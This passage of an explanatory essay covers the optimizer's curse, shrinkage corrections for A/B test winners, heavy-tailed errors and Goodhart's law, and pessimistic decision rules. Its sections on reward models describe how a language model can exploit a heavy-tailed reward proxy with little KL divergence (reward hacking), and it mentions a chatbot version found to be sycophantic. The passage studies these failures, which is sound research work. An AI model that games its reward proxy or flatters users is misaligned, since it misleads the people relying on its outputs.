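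Shrinkage also led to better choices when the experiment ran in stages under Thompson sampling, which gives each version a share of the next users equal to the current probability that it is the best. In a typical experiment, shrinkage reduced cumulative regret (the total value lost by showing people inferior versions) by about 10 percent in the median simulation. Raw scores exaggerate an early leader's advantage, so without shrinkage the procedure shifts users to that version too soon. In one experiment examined closely, shrinkage spread early testing over the top four versions.

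Meta had repeated 167 of its experiments with the same treatment on new participants, which gave Mudd and colleagues a better check than simulated data. The original measurements differed from the repeats by 0.128 percentage points on average. Shrinkage with a normal prior cut this difference by 12 percent, to 0.112, but it pulled the winners down too far. A modified rule that Mudd and colleagues call hybrid shrinkage cut it by 21 percent, to 0.101. The repeats are also noisy, and no correction can remove that noise, so these percentages understate the gain in accuracy.

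The hybrid rule gives each experiment its own prior variance, (V² + τ²)/4 when m is zero, in place of τ². A high score thus gets a wider prior and less shrinkage. With τ = σ = 1:

| Score | Amount removed, normal prior | Amount removed, hybrid rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.38 |

The correction peaks and then falls toward zero, much as it does in Tweedie's formula when high scores follow a power law. The drawback is that a score inflated by luck reduces its own correction. In simulations where the normal prior was exactly right, the hybrid rule necessarily had larger errors than ordinary shrinkage. It did better on the real experiments, which Mudd and colleagues attribute to a few unusually large effects that a normal prior doesn't allow for.

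### Correcting a winner from a single experiment

A company without Meta's record may have only the experiment in hand. Berman and colleagues compared corrections for this situation. They measured the difference between two treatments by Cohen's d, the gap in average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. Besides cross-fitting and empirical Bayes, the candidates included bootstrap correction, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much selection inflates the winner's score. Two others produce confidence intervals: empirical likelihood, which assumes no particular distribution of outcomes, and conditional inference, which allows for the fact that the option won. Their recommendations for two treatments are:

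| Cohen's d | Least bias in the winner's estimate | Least squared error | Most reliable 95 percent interval | Least regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Empirical Bayes or no correction | Empirical likelihood or conditional inference | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction |

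Squared error includes variance as well as bias, so cross-fitting can have the lowest bias but not the lowest squared error. When d is 0.8, so little bias is left that any correction mostly adds variance.

Regret depends only on which treatment the company chooses. With equal groups of n₁ and n₂ people, average regret is the gap between the treatments, Δ, multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse one:

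Δ · Φ(−Δ / (s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)))

Here s is the standard deviation of individual outcomes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choosing on half the data doubles the variance of the comparison. With 50 people per treatment and a d of 0.2, the chance of picking the worse treatment rises from 16 to 24 percent. Bootstrap correction uses all the data to choose and then adjusts only the estimate, so it has the same regret as the uncorrected ranking.

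Empirical Bayes couldn't have improved the choice here either. Shrinking two scores toward their own average never reverses their order, even if one is much less reliable, because each stays on its own side of the average. Empirical Bayes also has to estimate τ from the single gap between the two scores, and when the treatments are equally good, that estimate is zero about 68 percent of the time. These simulations are therefore a poor guide to how shrinkage performs with a prior from hundreds of past experiments.

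Berman and colleagues also used data from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, to simulate experiments with two to ten versions. They estimated that 82 percent of versions on the platform had no effect. The uncorrected winner's bias grew with the number of versions. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions, and empirical Bayes became more competitive as the number rose, perhaps because it had more scores from which to estimate the prior. The uncorrected ranking still had the lowest regret for every number of versions.

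### Checking predictions against outcomes

A chooser who keeps records can plot what each chosen option turned out to be worth against its shrunken value. If the model is right, the points scatter around a line through the origin with a slope of one, even though every option was selected for its high estimate. If the prior mean is right but B is wrong, the slope is the correct B divided by the B in use, so using 0.7 where 0.5 is correct gives a slope of 0.71. Random noise in the outcomes spreads the points without changing the slope.

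Grouping the same records by the number of options compared gives a second check. Expected disappointment, measured from the shrunken value, should be zero for searches of every size. With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, two different mistakes produce two different patterns:

| Options (n) | From raw score | Correct model | B of 0.7 instead of 0.5 | Prior mean too high by 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
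| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Disappointment that rises with n suggests too little shrinkage. If disappointment is the same at every n, the prior mean is more likely to be wrong. Disappointment measured against the raw score can't be used for this check, because it rises with n even when the model is correct.

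Detecting the trend takes a lot of data. If each outcome is measured with an error of σ = 1, about 30 decisions among ten options would distinguish a disappointment of 0.44 from zero at two standard errors. Distinguishing 0.44 at ten options from 0.71 at a hundred would take about 160 decisions at each number of options. Mudd and colleagues did a similar check in simulation, varying the threshold a result had to pass, and found that shrinkage with a correct prior had no bias at any threshold. Their comparison with repeated experiments doesn't break the errors down by how many versions competed.

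Mudd and colleagues also recommend predictive checks, which simulate scores from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. In the ten-project example, the model implies scores with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, so the best of ten would reach 20 about one time in five. A best score of 35 would almost never occur under this model, so observing one would suggest that the prior or the error model has tails that are too thin.

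You can't verify B from the scores alone. A prior with τ = 4 and errors with σ = 3 produce the same distribution of scores as τ = 3 and σ = 4, but B is 0.64 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Telling them apart requires outcomes, repeat measurements or independent knowledge of σ.

### Held-out data

Sample splitting provides a repeat measurement without a new study. The analyst picks the winner using one half of the data and scores it again using the other half. The average drop in the winner's score measures how much noise inflated it. This drop is larger than it would be with the full data because scores from half the data are noisier.

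Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times with different parts held out, has a milder form of the same problem. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) illustrate this by choosing how cautious a portfolio selection rule should be, given 100 observations of returns on 40 assets. Judging each portfolio by the data used to select it made its cost look too low. Five-fold cross-validation made the cost look too high, because each trial portfolio was chosen using only 80 observations. Leaving out one observation at a time nearly removes this second bias but requires solving the optimization problem a hundred more times. Their formula needs only one solution to estimate the bias from reusing the data, and it identified the level of caution that was actually best. Unlike cross-validation, it requires a mathematical description of the costs and the decision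 rule.

All these methods test a proxy against itself. Suppose a score is the sum of a true value, a systematic error and noise, which vary independently with standard deviations of one. The variance of the scores is 3. Subtracting the known noise variance leaves 2, and using this as τ² in an empirical Bayes calculation gives B = 2/3. The correct value is 1/3, because true value accounts for only a third of the variance. With ten options, the winning score averages 2.67 and the shrunken value 1.78. A held-out score for the winner has the same systematic error, so it also averages 1.78 and the forecast looks perfect, but the winner's true value averages only 0.89. Held-out scores plotted against predictions would have a slope of one, although the slope for true values would be one half.

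Splitting can't separate real value from systematic error, because the covariance between an option's two scores is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the systematic errors. Separating them requires a measurement that doesn't share those errors.

Zhu and colleagues had such a measurement for one kind of fault, because they scored every version's messages for safety violations and sycophancy as well as measuring next-day return. In one round, a version designed to be briefer had an acceptable return rate, but 13.8 percent of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7 percent for the existing version, so they excluded it. A second test of next-day return would not have caught this. They don't know how much the versions they adopted relieve users' symptoms, since that takes too long to measure in each round. They rely on an association between engagement and improvement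 among the chatbot's users, which doesn't establish that a version with a higher return rate does more good.

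## What happens when the prior or the error model is wrong

Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment only if the prior and the error model match the process that produced the options and their scores, and no real model matches exactly. The harm from a mismatch depends on its type and on how many options the chooser compares.

### How search magnifies a mistake

Suppose the correct shrinkage factor is B, but the chooser uses B′. An option with score V then gets a forecast of m + B′(V − m), while its posterior mean is really m + B(V − m), so the forecast is too high by (B′ − B)(V − m). Scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the winner's score is on average e(n) of these standard deviations above m, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The remaining disappointment is therefore

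(B′ − B) · √(τ² + σ²) · e(n)

If τ = σ = 1, B is one half, but a chooser who believes that σ is 0.5 uses B′ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

| Options (n) | Disappointment from raw score | Disappointment after shrinking with B′ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 2.06 |

The faulty correction removes 40 percent of the bias in a search of any size. The remaining bias grows with n, even though the mistake about σ stays the same.

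Overestimating τ has the same effect. With the correct σ, a chooser who takes τ to be 2 instead of 1 also gets a B′ of 0.8. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people usually err in this direction, because they express ignorance by choosing a prior that is flatter and wider than the real distribution. A wider prior makes the chooser more credulous because it assigns more probability to very high true values.

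A mistake that applies equally to every option, such as a wrong m or a wrong but positive B′, makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change the ranking. Mistakes about particular options can change the choice. In the earlier comparison of a careful and a rough estimate, the rough one scored 5 with σ = 2 and shrank to 1.0, below the careful one's 2.4. A chooser who believes the rough estimate's σ is only 1 will shrink it to 2.5 and pick that option.

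### When the choice itself fails

Suppose that each option has a one in 1,000 chance of being a glitch, which scores 10 but is worth −5. An example is a web page whose crash the software records as a thousand sales. The other options follow the standard case, with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1. A chooser who assumes normal errors halves every score, so a glitch gets a forecast of 5 and beats practically every other option. The chance of picking a glitch is therefore practically the chance that at least one of the n options is a glitch, which is 1 − 0.999^n.

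| Options (n) | Chance of picking a glitch | Average forecast | Average true value | Average true value if the chooser could avoid glitches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.08 | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.00 | −2.32 | 2.29 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 4.98 | −4.95 | 2.60 |

The average true value of the chosen option peaks at about 1.27, with roughly 40 options. Beyond about 350 options, the chooser would do better to pick at random. The forecast keeps rising as options are added, so the search appears to improve even after the true value starts to fall.

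A Bayesian whose model includes the glitches avoids this problem. An ordinary option scores 10 or more about once in 1.3 trillion cases, so a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a glitch, and the posterior mean is −5. The chooser skips that option and keeps the full benefit of the larger search. The assumed frequency of glitches doesn't have to be right. Even if the chooser thought that only one option in a billion was a glitch, a score of 10 would still be more than a thousand times likelier to come from a glitch than from an ordinary option.

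Leaving glitches out of the model is much worse than getting their frequency wrong. Suppose a Bayesian is sure that errors are normal and estimates τ and σ from unlimited records of scores and true values. The glitches raise the estimated variance of the errors from 1 to 1.22 and that of the true values from 1 to 1.02, so B falls from 0.50 to 0.46. An option with a score of 10 then has a forecast of about 4.6 and is still chosen. More data can't fix this, because every model the Bayesian considers assumes normal errors.

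A score of 10 would at least fail the predictive checks described earlier. Glitches with less extreme scores are harder to spot. Suppose their scores are normal around 5 with a standard deviation of one. In a search of a thousand ordinary options, the best scores above 5 about 18 percent of the time, so a winning score of 5 raises no alarm. The correct posterior means are nevertheless very different from those of the normal-error model:

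| Score | Chance that it is a glitch | Posterior mean with glitches in the model | Posterior mean assuming normal errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.69 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 42% | −0.67 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 87% | −3.99 | 3.0 |

A score of about 3.8 predicts the highest true value. Above that, a higher score predicts a lower true value, so picking the option with the highest score is the wrong rule.

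### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors don't have to come in a separate lump to have this effect. Tweedie's formula, which assumes normal errors and allows any prior, has a mirror image for normal true values and errors of any shape. The derivation is the same with the two roles exchanged, and it gives

E[μ | V = v] = m − τ² · d/dv ln f(v)

where f is again the density of the scores. In the original formula, the slope of ln f determines how much to subtract from the score. Here it determines how much true value to expect at all. With m = 0 and a standard deviation of one for whichever component is normal, the two formulas give these posterior means:

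| Shape of f in the upper tail | Score of 5, normal errors | Score of 10, normal errors | Score of 5, normal true values | Score of 10, normal true values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, variance 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Exponential, proportional to e^(−v) | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, proportional to v^(−4) | 4.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the power-law row, a score of 10 is worth 9.6 if the heavy tail comes from exceptional options and 0.4 if it comes from exceptional errors. As with B, a chooser can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

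Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain the difference between normal and heavy-tailed distributions by considering the most likely way to get a very high score. With normal distributions, two moderately rare events are more likely than one extremely rare event, so a high score usually combines a good true value with a lucky error. With heavy tails, one extreme event is more likely than two moderate ones, so the score is almost all value or almost all error. If the errors also have a heavier tail than the true values, the extreme event is nearly always an error. For tails that fall off like e^(−x^c), the change between the two cases occurs at c = 1, the exponential.

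The same authors, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proved a precise version. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider everything that scores above a threshold t and let t rise. They assume that errors are independent of true values, and they get two opposite results:

- The average true value above the threshold falls back to the average of the whole population if the errors are subexponential, roughly meaning that their tail is heavier than any exponential, and the true values have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. The chance of a true value above t, multiplied by t^p for some p greater than one, has to become negligible beside the chance of an error above t.
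- The average true value grows without limit if the errors have a tail thinner than any exponential and the true values have a finite mean but no upper bound.

"Catastrophic" in their title refers to the first result, in which extreme selection achieves no more than no selection. One reader of the original post objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing an old skill when it learns a new one. They added that a language model no better aligned than the pretrained model it was built from, before any alignment methods were applied, would be a bad result for the developer.

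The limit does not show how soon the decline begins. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates the decline in a population of 50 firms. Half of new firms have a skill of 1 and half a skill of 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term that it keeps for life. In every period, the worst-performing 10 percent exit and new firms replace them. When luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has power-law tails, the share rises at first and then drops back to nearly half. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

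With this t-distribution, the odds that a firm with performance p is skilled are (1 + p²) to (1 + (p − 1)²). The share of firms that are skilled peaks at 72 percent at a performance of about 1.6, then falls to 55 percent at 10 and 50.5 percent at 100. With normally distributed luck, the share rises from 75 percent at 1.6 to 99.99 percent at 10.

The decline disappeared when Denrell and colleagues drew new luck for every firm in every period. The share of skilled firms then rose steadily, even with the t-distribution, because survivors had to pass many separate tests. When luck is permanent, as a systematic error is, repeating the test only selects more strictly for the same luck.

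Heavy tails can also arise when normal errors differ in size and the chooser doesn't know which options have the large ones. Suppose 99 percent of options have σ = 1 and the rest have σ = 3, with τ = 1 for all. An option that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 1.84, but one that scores 7 has an expected true value of only 0.73, because it is almost certainly one of the badly measured options. In a search of a million, the best-scoring of the 10,000 badly measured options scores 12.2 on average and has an expected true value of 1.2. The best-scoring of the others averages 6.9 and has an expected true value of 3.4, but a chooser who assumes all scores are equally reliable will pick the badly measured option.

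*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) presents a model in which the most successful people may have less merit than those just below them. As *A normative theory of luck* describes the model, exceptional success tends to occur in settings where early success strongly reinforces itself, so early luck can outweigh merit. The result requires settings to differ in how much they amplify luck. If an observer could see which setting each person came from, ordinary shrinkage with a separate B for each setting would correct the estimates.

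El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "weak" when the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers goes to zero, and "strong" when it becomes negative. One of their cases falls on the exponential boundary. True values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the errors are exponential and independent. Once the threshold t is above 1, an option with true value μ passes it with probability proportional to e^(λμ), where 1/λ is the standard deviation of the errors. Raising t further reduces all these probabilities by the same factor, so the average true value of the options that pass doesn't change. It stays at 0.90 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and at 0.58 if the standard deviation is 1.

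For power-law errors, their rule of thumb is to select no smaller a fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their formula implies that with ρ = 0.99 the correlation among the top scorers holds up until the selected fraction is about one in 50 billion. Even this understates the difference between the two kinds of error. With independent normal errors, the correlation among the top scorers also eventually goes to zero, but the winner's expected true value keeps rising in proportion to its score, so that correlation is a poor guide to whether selection is still working.

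### Errors that depend on the true value

If errors are independent of true values, selecting everything above a threshold can't do worse on average than picking at random, because a better option needs a smaller error to pass and is therefore at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Heavy tails can leave a search no better than random picking, but they can't produce the −5 in the glitch example. That result requires large positive errors to occur mainly on bad options.

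Several readers of Thomas and Kwa's post thought independence implausible for this reason. One pointed out that smiles normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more artificial faces than real ones. Similarly, an expert's rating of a research proposal is informative until the proposal contains skilled manipulation. The post lists independence as a strong assumption that real cases violate. Thomas and Kwa wanted to show that search can fail even when independence holds.

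It is not enough for errors to be unbiased and light-tailed at every true value. Kwa and colleagues first hoped that this weaker assumption would do, but they give a counterexample. True values are standard normal. Errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If every option had the larger errors, a score of 10 would predict a true value of 2. Measuring the extreme options exactly makes the search worse, because the same score then predicts only 0.56. A true value of 10 is so rare that the score almost certainly belongs to an ordinary option with a huge error, and very good options no longer get the positive errors that could lift them to the top. Under extreme selection, the predicted true value approaches 1, because options at the top of the ordinary range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues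 put this limit at zero, but either way the true value stops growing.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average true value of the selected options goes to minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heavier at lower true values. A chooser with unbiased scores could know m, τ and σ exactly and still do unlimited harm by selecting more strictly.

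Dependence is not always so damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true value and the error be jointly normal with covariance c. The average true value of options that score above a high threshold t is then about

t · (τ² + c)/(τ² + σ² + 2c)

The assumption that τ is larger than σ makes the fraction positive, so more selection always helps. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With τ = 1, σ = 2 and c = −1.5, the expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. But if the variables are jointly normal, the same linear relationship holds across the whole range of scores, so a modest sample of ordinary options would reveal the problem before any large search.

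Their second example combines a power-law error with dependence, so that large errors go with low true values. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options falls to zero, its minimum. They report that it falls faster when the tail is lighter, but this depends on measuring selection by the threshold. If selection is measured by the fraction of options selected, the top fraction α of scorers has, in the limit, an average true value of about α whatever the thickness of the tail. This is a single constructed case, but it shows that a lighter tail offers no protection when the errors are concentrated on the worst options.

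Kwa and colleagues tried to find out which of these cases describes one kind of real proxy, the reward models that score a language model's answers. Developers commonly train a language model to earn high reward while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the probabilities of its answers have moved. With a heavy-tailed reward, this penalty can fail completely. If training raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, the average reward goes up by about c or more. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P), where P is the original probability of a reward above t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. The model can therefore gain any amount of average reward with almost no divergence, and the gain may be all error.

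Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards one widely used reward model gave to 16,000 answers from a language model looked approximately normal. They also searched for unusual text with high reward and found a sequence scoring 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The original model would almost never have produced this sequence, so using it once in a hundred answers would cause a large divergence from that model while raising the average reward by about 0.02. These results are reassuring because light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, though such a search covers only a tiny part of the possible text. However, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't explain earlier experiments in which optimizing harder against small reward models eventually made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

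### Whether a better model is enough

In the glitch example, adding the glitches to the model fully solved the problem, which suggests fixing a bad model by improving it. Alignment writers have argued about how widely this applies. Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for what happens when a powerful AI maximizes a proxy for human values and so finds the outcomes that the proxy overrates. He doubts that a Bayesian correction can prevent this. If the prior or the estimated variances are badly wrong anywhere, a wide enough search will tend to find the options that the error makes look better than they are.

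Yudkowsky also thinks it isn't enough for the AI to treat its proxy as an uncertain estimate, because people still have to define what it is estimating. Suppose they define human values by some reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats human protests as evidence about what people value. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain of what the definition implies. If the definition implies giving everyone heroin, protests no longer count as evidence. The AI's uncertainty prevented harm only while it happened to be large where the definition was wrong. Yudkowsky adds that the exact conditions for the curse are unknown, and that with jointly normal variables the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice.

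Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, is more optimistic. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he considers an agent that knows its proxy's values but not its errors. If the agent thinks that every pattern of errors is as likely as its exact opposite, the errors cancel and it simply maximizes the proxy. Now tell it one more thing, that maximizing the proxy would leave people worse off than some default. Write t for the option with the top score and d for the default. Then μ(t) < μ(d), and since μ equals V minus the error,

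error(t) − error(d) > V(t) − V(d)

The agent now knows that the top option's error exceeds the default's by more than its lead in score. Suppose the default scores 0 with no error, and the top option scores 10 with an error of either +15 or −15. The top option's true value is then either −5 or 25, which averages 10. Because the agent knows the error is greater than 10, it can rule out 25, so it rejects the option. Armstrong adds that a more powerful agent can find options with higher scores, so the error must be larger to exceed the lead. In this setup, knowing that Goodhart's law applies justifies a correction that grows with the strength of the search.

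One commenter replied that the inequality covers only one option, so unless the agent knows how errors on different options are related, it can pick another that exploits the proxy in a different way. A second commenter described someone whose true value is x + 2y but who tracks only x, where x and y can total at most 20. The person starts with x = 2 and y = 10, for a value of 22. Raising x to 10 increases the value to 30, but raising it to 20 forces y to zero and reduces the value to 20, less than at the start. Knowing that the proxy omits a factor wouldn't be enough to tell the person where to stop.

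Armstrong claimed more broadly that people who account properly for all their uncertainty no longer have a Goodhart problem. Abram Demski had once believed something similar, at least for the ordinary optimizer's curse, and explained why he changed his mind in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He argued that a weighted mixture of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy. The mixture may withstand more optimization than each proxy alone, but he saw no reason to expect it to withstand unlimited optimization.

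Demski's more precise objections concern calibration and realizability. Estimates are calibrated if raising or lowering all the estimates of a given size wouldn't improve them. Bayesian updating guarantees this only if the truth is among the hypotheses, which is the realizability condition. The chooser with the normal-error model has neither. Grouping its past forecasts by size would show that options forecast at about 4.6 turned out to be worth −5, but the Bayesian update keeps producing those forecasts. A learner that corrected its estimates from such records would stop picking glitches after a few bad experiences. Demski accepts that calibration does much to correct the ordinary curse, but it can't help with extreme options of a kind that has hardly ever come up.

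Realizability isn't enough either when the uncertainty is about what to value. Suppose three descriptions of human values have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, each rating outcomes from 0 to 1, and the first is correct. One outcome rates 1 on the first description and 0 on the others, for a weighted average of 0.4. Another rates 0 on the first and 1 on the others, for an average of 0.6. A maximizer chooses the second outcome, which is worthless. In Demski's first-pass analysis, the correct description needs a weight above one half to be sure of any influence. A weight of one in a billion was enough in the glitch example because the score was strong evidence for the glitch hypothesis. Here the outcomes provide no evidence about which description is right, so the correct one has only its initial weight.

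Armstrong agreed in the comments that realizability was necessary. But he said that his project defined human preferences by the procedure that constructs them, so a large enough set of hypotheses would include the correct answer by definition. He also thought that a model doesn't have to predict every future problem, as long as it will classify each one as a problem when it comes up. Finally, he said that the one-half threshold depends on value being roughly proportional to resources. If losing something essential is disastrous, a small weight on the correct description gives plenty of protection. If the second outcome in the example rates −10 on the correct description instead of 0, its average falls from 0.6 to −3.4, and the maximizer avoids it.

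Demski accepted that this kind of information reduces the problem but was not sure it could remove it. He also suggested that the hypotheses would tend to agree because they generalize from the same evidence, which would make it harder for an outcome to score well under most of them but disastrously under one. He doubted that this was enough. I think Armstrong's conditional claim is correct, but Demski better explains why nobody can be confident that its condition holds. Armstrong's first point moves the risk from the list of hypotheses to the procedure that defines the right answer, which is where Yudkowsky's brain-scanning AI went wrong.

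### Priors without data

Christian Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, raises a more practical objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He allows that a Bayesian correction may be excellent for an organization that can compare many past estimates with measured results, but charities and their funders rarely have such records. He borrows David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one, and he thinks telling people to use a prior is often an example.

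Smith's main case is GiveWell's support for treating children for parasitic worms, which depends heavily on follow-ups to one study that found large gains in adult income. The children in that study had much heavier infections than most children treated today, and no measured improvement in health readily explains the gains. An analyst has to choose a number for how well the result applies to children treated today. For more speculative causes, there is even less evidence to base the numbers on. Smith describes estimating the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime at one in 10,000, then at one in 100, and settling on one in 1,000 as a compromise.

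The shrinkage formula shows how much such guesses can matter. Take the earlier comparison between a modest option, which scores 1 with an error of 0.5, and a speculative one, which scores 1,000 with an error of 1,000. Both have a prior mean of zero:

| Assumed τ | Modest option after shrinkage | Speculative option after shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 9.9 |
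| 1,000 | 1.00 | 500 |

The choice switches at a τ of about 32. Someone who can't say whether τ is closer to 10 or 100 can't use the formula to choose between these options, and two scores are too few to help estimate τ.

Karnofsky proposed relying on intuition, which he thought drew on far more information than anyone could write down. Christian Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight but doesn't think they amount to a prior. If Karnofsky could describe his prior, he could do the calculation, yet he says a formal calculation is rarely reasonable. Smith argues that calling this judgment Bayesian makes ordinary critical thinking sound like a proven method.

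He offers no replacement formula. He advises distrusting models outside the range where people have tested them, preferring options that look good under several different models, learning more about the subject, and funding projects whose results come in soon enough to show how good the estimates were. Choosing the option that looks good under the most models still creates a selection problem, because it means picking the highest of many imperfect scores, and the models may share a mistake. Funding projects with early results is the most useful suggestion, because it would produce the records of estimates and outcomes that a trustworthy prior requires. It is also the hardest to apply to causes such as preventing human extinction, where nobody can observe the result in time.

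## Pessimistic decision rules and what they cost

Someone who can't defend any particular prior can still be deliberately cautious by using a pessimistic rule. These rules either penalize options for uncertainty or rank them by how badly each could turn out. Several are in common use, and they can lead to different choices from the same figures.

### The rules on one table

Suppose a manufacturer can repair its old plant, extend it or build a new one. The manager has three hypotheses about future demand and gives them equal weight. Each one implies a value for each project, in millions of dollars:

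| Project | Weak demand | Steady demand | Strong demand | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Extension | 5 | 6 | 19 | 10 | 6.38 |
| New plant | −6 | 15 | 27 | 12 | 13.64 |

A manager who trusts the equal weights and cares only about the average should build the new plant.

The lower confidence bound rule subtracts β standard deviations from each estimate and picks the option with the highest result. With β = 1, the manager repairs the old plant. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) describes this kind of pessimism as the most common approach for deciding from a fixed set of data.

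The maximin rule picks the option with the highest worst-case value, which here is the extension. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), gave the standard version, which uses a set of priors instead of one. For each option, the chooser calculates the expected utility under every prior in the set and keeps the lowest figure. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of these are standard, such as transitivity, but two are distinctive:

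- Certainty independence: mixing two options in the same proportion with the same sure payoff doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- Uncertainty aversion: a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

The second axiom favors hedging. If one option pays 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under another, and a second option pays the reverse, each has a worst case of 0, but an even split between them guarantees 5. The theorem doesn't specify which priors belong in the set or show that people who follow the axioms get better results.

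*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines maximin with a stricter test. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. Choosing the extension over the repair passes this test. The test doesn't rank the extension against the new plant, because one does better if demand is weak and the other if demand is steady. Choosing the one with the better worst case is then "subjectively rational".

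A weighted mix of mean and worst case is less extreme than maximin. With half the weight on each, the extension wins, and the new plant wins only if the worst case gets less than about 15 percent of the weight. Other compromises work in similar ways:

- Hurwicz's criterion, as *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) explains, mixes the worst case with the best case instead of the mean. Equal weights again favor the extension, by 12 to the new plant's 10.5.
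- Average value at risk is the mean of the worst outcomes, up to some fraction of the total probability. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) shows that it runs from the ordinary mean to the worst case as that fraction shrinks. Averaging the worst two of the three hypotheses gives 5.5 for the extension and 4.5 for each of the others.
- Variational preferences, which *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes, add an amount to the values under each less plausible hypothesis before taking the minimum. A manager who thinks weak demand unlikely might add 13 to every value under it. The lowest figures then become 5, 6 and 7, and the new plant wins.

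Ben-Haim's info-gap rule starts from a required value q. Each option has a score V and an error scale s, and its true value may lie up to h error scales from its score, where nobody knows h. The worst value at a given h is V − hs. Setting this equal to q gives the largest error that the option can tolerate, which Ben-Haim calls its robustness:

h = (V − q)/s

The rule picks the option with the highest robustness, counting negative values as zero. An option that scores exactly q has no robustness, so the chooser has to accept less than the score to gain any.

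The table below uses the standard deviation as the error scale:

| Rule | Repair | Extension | New plant | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 5 | 10 | 12 | New plant |
| Lower confidence bound, β = 1 | 4.18 | 3.62 | −1.64 | Repair |
| Maximin | 4 | 5 | −6 | Extension |
| Half mean, half worst case | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 | Extension |
| Info-gap, required value 3 | 2.45 | 1.10 | 0.66 | Repair |
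| Info-gap, required value 9 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.22 | New plant |

The info-gap choice is the repair when the required value is below 4.27, the extension from there to 8.24, and the new plant above that. A firm that will go bankrupt unless it makes $9 million has good reason to gamble on the new plant, although few people would call that choice pessimistic.

The info-gap rule is a lower confidence bound rule that derives β from the requirement q. The highest robustness is the largest β at which some option's lower bound still reaches q, which is 2.45 when q is 3. For a fixed q, adding options to the search can raise this β but cannot lower it.

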